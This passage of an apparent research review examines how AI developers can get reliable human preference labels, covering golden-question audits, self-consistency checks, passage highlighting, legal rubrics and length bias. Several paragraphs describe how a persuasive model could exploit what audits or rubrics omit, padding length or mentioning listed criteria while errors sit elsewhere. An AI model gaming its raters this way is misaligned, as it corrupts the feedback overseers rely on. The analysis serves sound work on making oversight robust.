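Bloedel and Segal (2023) reach a bleaker conclusion about crowds in *The Costly Wisdom of Inattentive Crowds*. They study how to buy information as cheaply as possible from many people who ration their attention, using payments that can depend on what people report and on what turns out to be true. If people don't mind risk, a prediction market, in which they bet on the answer, does as well as paying for effort that everyone can see. If they do mind it, no scheme does nearly as well, and spreading the work over a very large crowd doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues' loss shrinks because the developer audits each rater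 more often, not because it hires more raters. Both papers' payment schemes require someone to find out the truth eventually, which nobody does for many AI answers.

### Choosing what to audit

A golden question needs a clear right answer, because otherwise a careful rater may fail it for holding a reasonable opinion. It must also look like the other comparisons so that raters don't save their effort for it. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest using the comparisons where an existing reward model is most confident, perhaps with experts checking the selection. Among the 10% of comparisons where the model was most confident, its choice matched the recorded one more than 90% of the time on most of six preference datasets.

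One experiment tested this with 90 people on the research platform Prolific. Each person judged which of two answers was safer in nine comparisons, two of them golden, and could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both golden ones right. For half the people, the golden comparisons included an instruction to select a particular answer, as in many surveys, while for the rest they looked like ordinary comparisons.

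| Type of golden question | Accuracy on other questions, for those who passed | For those who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated careful people from careless ones somewhat better. But each person answered only seven other questions, so the 11-point gap amounts to less than one question per person. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

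If an audit uses the questions a reward model is most certain about, a rater who judges by tone may pass it. Reward models tend to prefer confident answers, so they may be most certain where raters also chose the confident answer. This problem matters more on the third view. Golden questions would test such a rater better if they included persuasive wrong answers, with errors that the developer had planted or that experts had found in the latest model's work. Telling her the result afterwards could also help, since people trust a confident source less once they have seen it make a mistake.

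Expert audits are expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that on datasets where the two answers are often close, an inspector needs to check between 100 and 500 labels to judge an annotator reliably, even if the inspector knows how the whole population would vote. For an annotator who labels 1,000 comparisons a week, that is between a tenth and half of a week's work.

Their alternative is to give the same annotator some comparisons twice and see whether she agrees with herself. In their coin-flip model of carelessness, where η is again the chance that she is careful and δ measures how far even careful judgments vary,

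P(same choice twice) = (1 + η(1 − δ)) / 2

With δ = 0.02, a rater who is careful 95% of the time repeats her choice on 97% of pairs, and one who is careful 60% of the time repeats it on 79%. In simulations based on real preference data, checking for this consistency usually came closer to the ideal contract than expert audits did, especially when the answers were hard to tell apart. But the check depends on careless raters choosing at random. A rater who always picks the more confident answer agrees with herself every time, and would collect the full bonus without checking anything.

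Audits with bonuses therefore suit raters who could check more carefully but choose not to. When time is short, they mostly reward raters who happen to be fast. A persuasive model could still exploit any kind of error the golden questions leave out, because raters who learn what the audits cover have no financial reason to look for anything else.

### Asking what is wrong with an answer

A developer can also get more from each comparison by asking narrower questions. Once a rater has read two answers, giving more detail takes little extra time. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators needed only about half a minute more to mark the passages they liked and disliked.

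The annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer, and ticked reasons for each. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the answers, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each rewrite produced a preference pair in which the revised answer was preferred to the version just before it. The researchers trained copies of the model on different sets of pairs and asked people to compare the results.

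| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo rating from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original answer and its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| Original answer and its final version | 277 | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1,303 | 1634 |

The best model led the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. But with 263 judgments in all, the 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Having more pairs explains little of the lead, since a version that used only as many rewriting steps as the other methods had pairs still scored 1620. The pairs probably help because the two answers differ mainly in the passage that someone complained about, so the model can learn what the preference was for.

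Asking raters to mark the exact passages that contain errors looks promising for a rater who judges by cues. She can't mark a passage she hasn't looked at, and a confident tone gives her nothing to highlight as an error. It should also help a rater with a time limit, as long as the limit allows the extra half-minute. But a rater who rations her attention still has to want to find the mistakes, and she could mark a few clumsy phrases and move on. CH-Wang and colleagues found almost no agreement between annotators on exact passages. They reasonably point out that nobody was asked to mark everything, but that also means agreement can't show who was careful.

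The human judges rated answers by preference, so the results don't show that the trained model was more accurate. Raters don't mark a false claim that sounds right, so it stays in every rewrite. If a rater marks a claim as unsupported, the model can satisfy her by adding a plausible source. Raters also can't highlight what an answer leaves out.

### Rubrics and overall preference

A rubric goes further by listing what the rater should look for. For each of the 30 legal tasks used by Yang and colleagues, legal experts had written a list of criteria that added points for things such as covering an issue and deducted them for faults such as invented material. The 51 lawyers scored answers against these lists for some tasks and made overall comparisons for others. A language model had written all the answers, each aimed at one of three levels of quality.

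| | Rubric | Overall comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Better version came out ahead | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling all lawyers | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Median time per judgment | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The narrower question took more than twice as long to answer and did far worse. The better and worse answers scored the same on about three-quarters of the criteria, so the rubrics mostly failed to capture the difference in quality. Other rubrics might do better.

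The overall comparisons may not be as good as they look, however, because in 99.3% of them the better version was also the longer one. Yang and colleagues therefore regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs to make it longer than the excellent one, and asked 12 of the lawyers to judge the pairs again. The excellent answer's share of the votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

To separate length from everything else, they assume that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If Q is the advantage from other differences and L the advantage from length, then

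0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L

0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

which gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070. About two-thirds of the excellent answers' original advantage went with length, and with equal lengths they would have won about 57% of the time. That is close to the rubric's 54%, although nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed. The longer rewrites may also have contained more useful analysis, so some of the effect could be good judgment. Still, these lawyers worked fast and favoured the longer answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hurried raters reward brevity.

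In the original comparisons, a larger difference in length did not make the lawyers noticeably more likely to choose the longer answer. They may have responded to which answer was longer rather than to how much longer it was. If so, a model would gain by writing an answer slightly longer than the competing one, and developers could remove most of the incentive by showing raters answers of similar length.

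Rubrics may be more useful for directing checks than for adding up points. A criterion such as "the cited case supports this claim" directs a rater who has time for one check to where it matters, so the choice isn't left to her or to how the answer is written. This fits the second view best. On the first view she also needs a reason to carry out the check, and on the third she may tick the box because the citation looks respectable. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform overall comparisons, not to replace them.

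With a fixed list, the model can also learn to mention every item while its mistakes concentrate in whatever the list omits. Assigning the listed criteria to raters at random would make it harder for the model to get away with merely mentioning them. If each of three raters checked two criteria out of ten, any one criterion would be checked at least once about 49% of the time, and each rater would have time to check her two properly. For this to affect what the model learns, the result of each check would have to count directly towards the reward, since one rater who finds an error can easily be outvoted by two who were checking something else.
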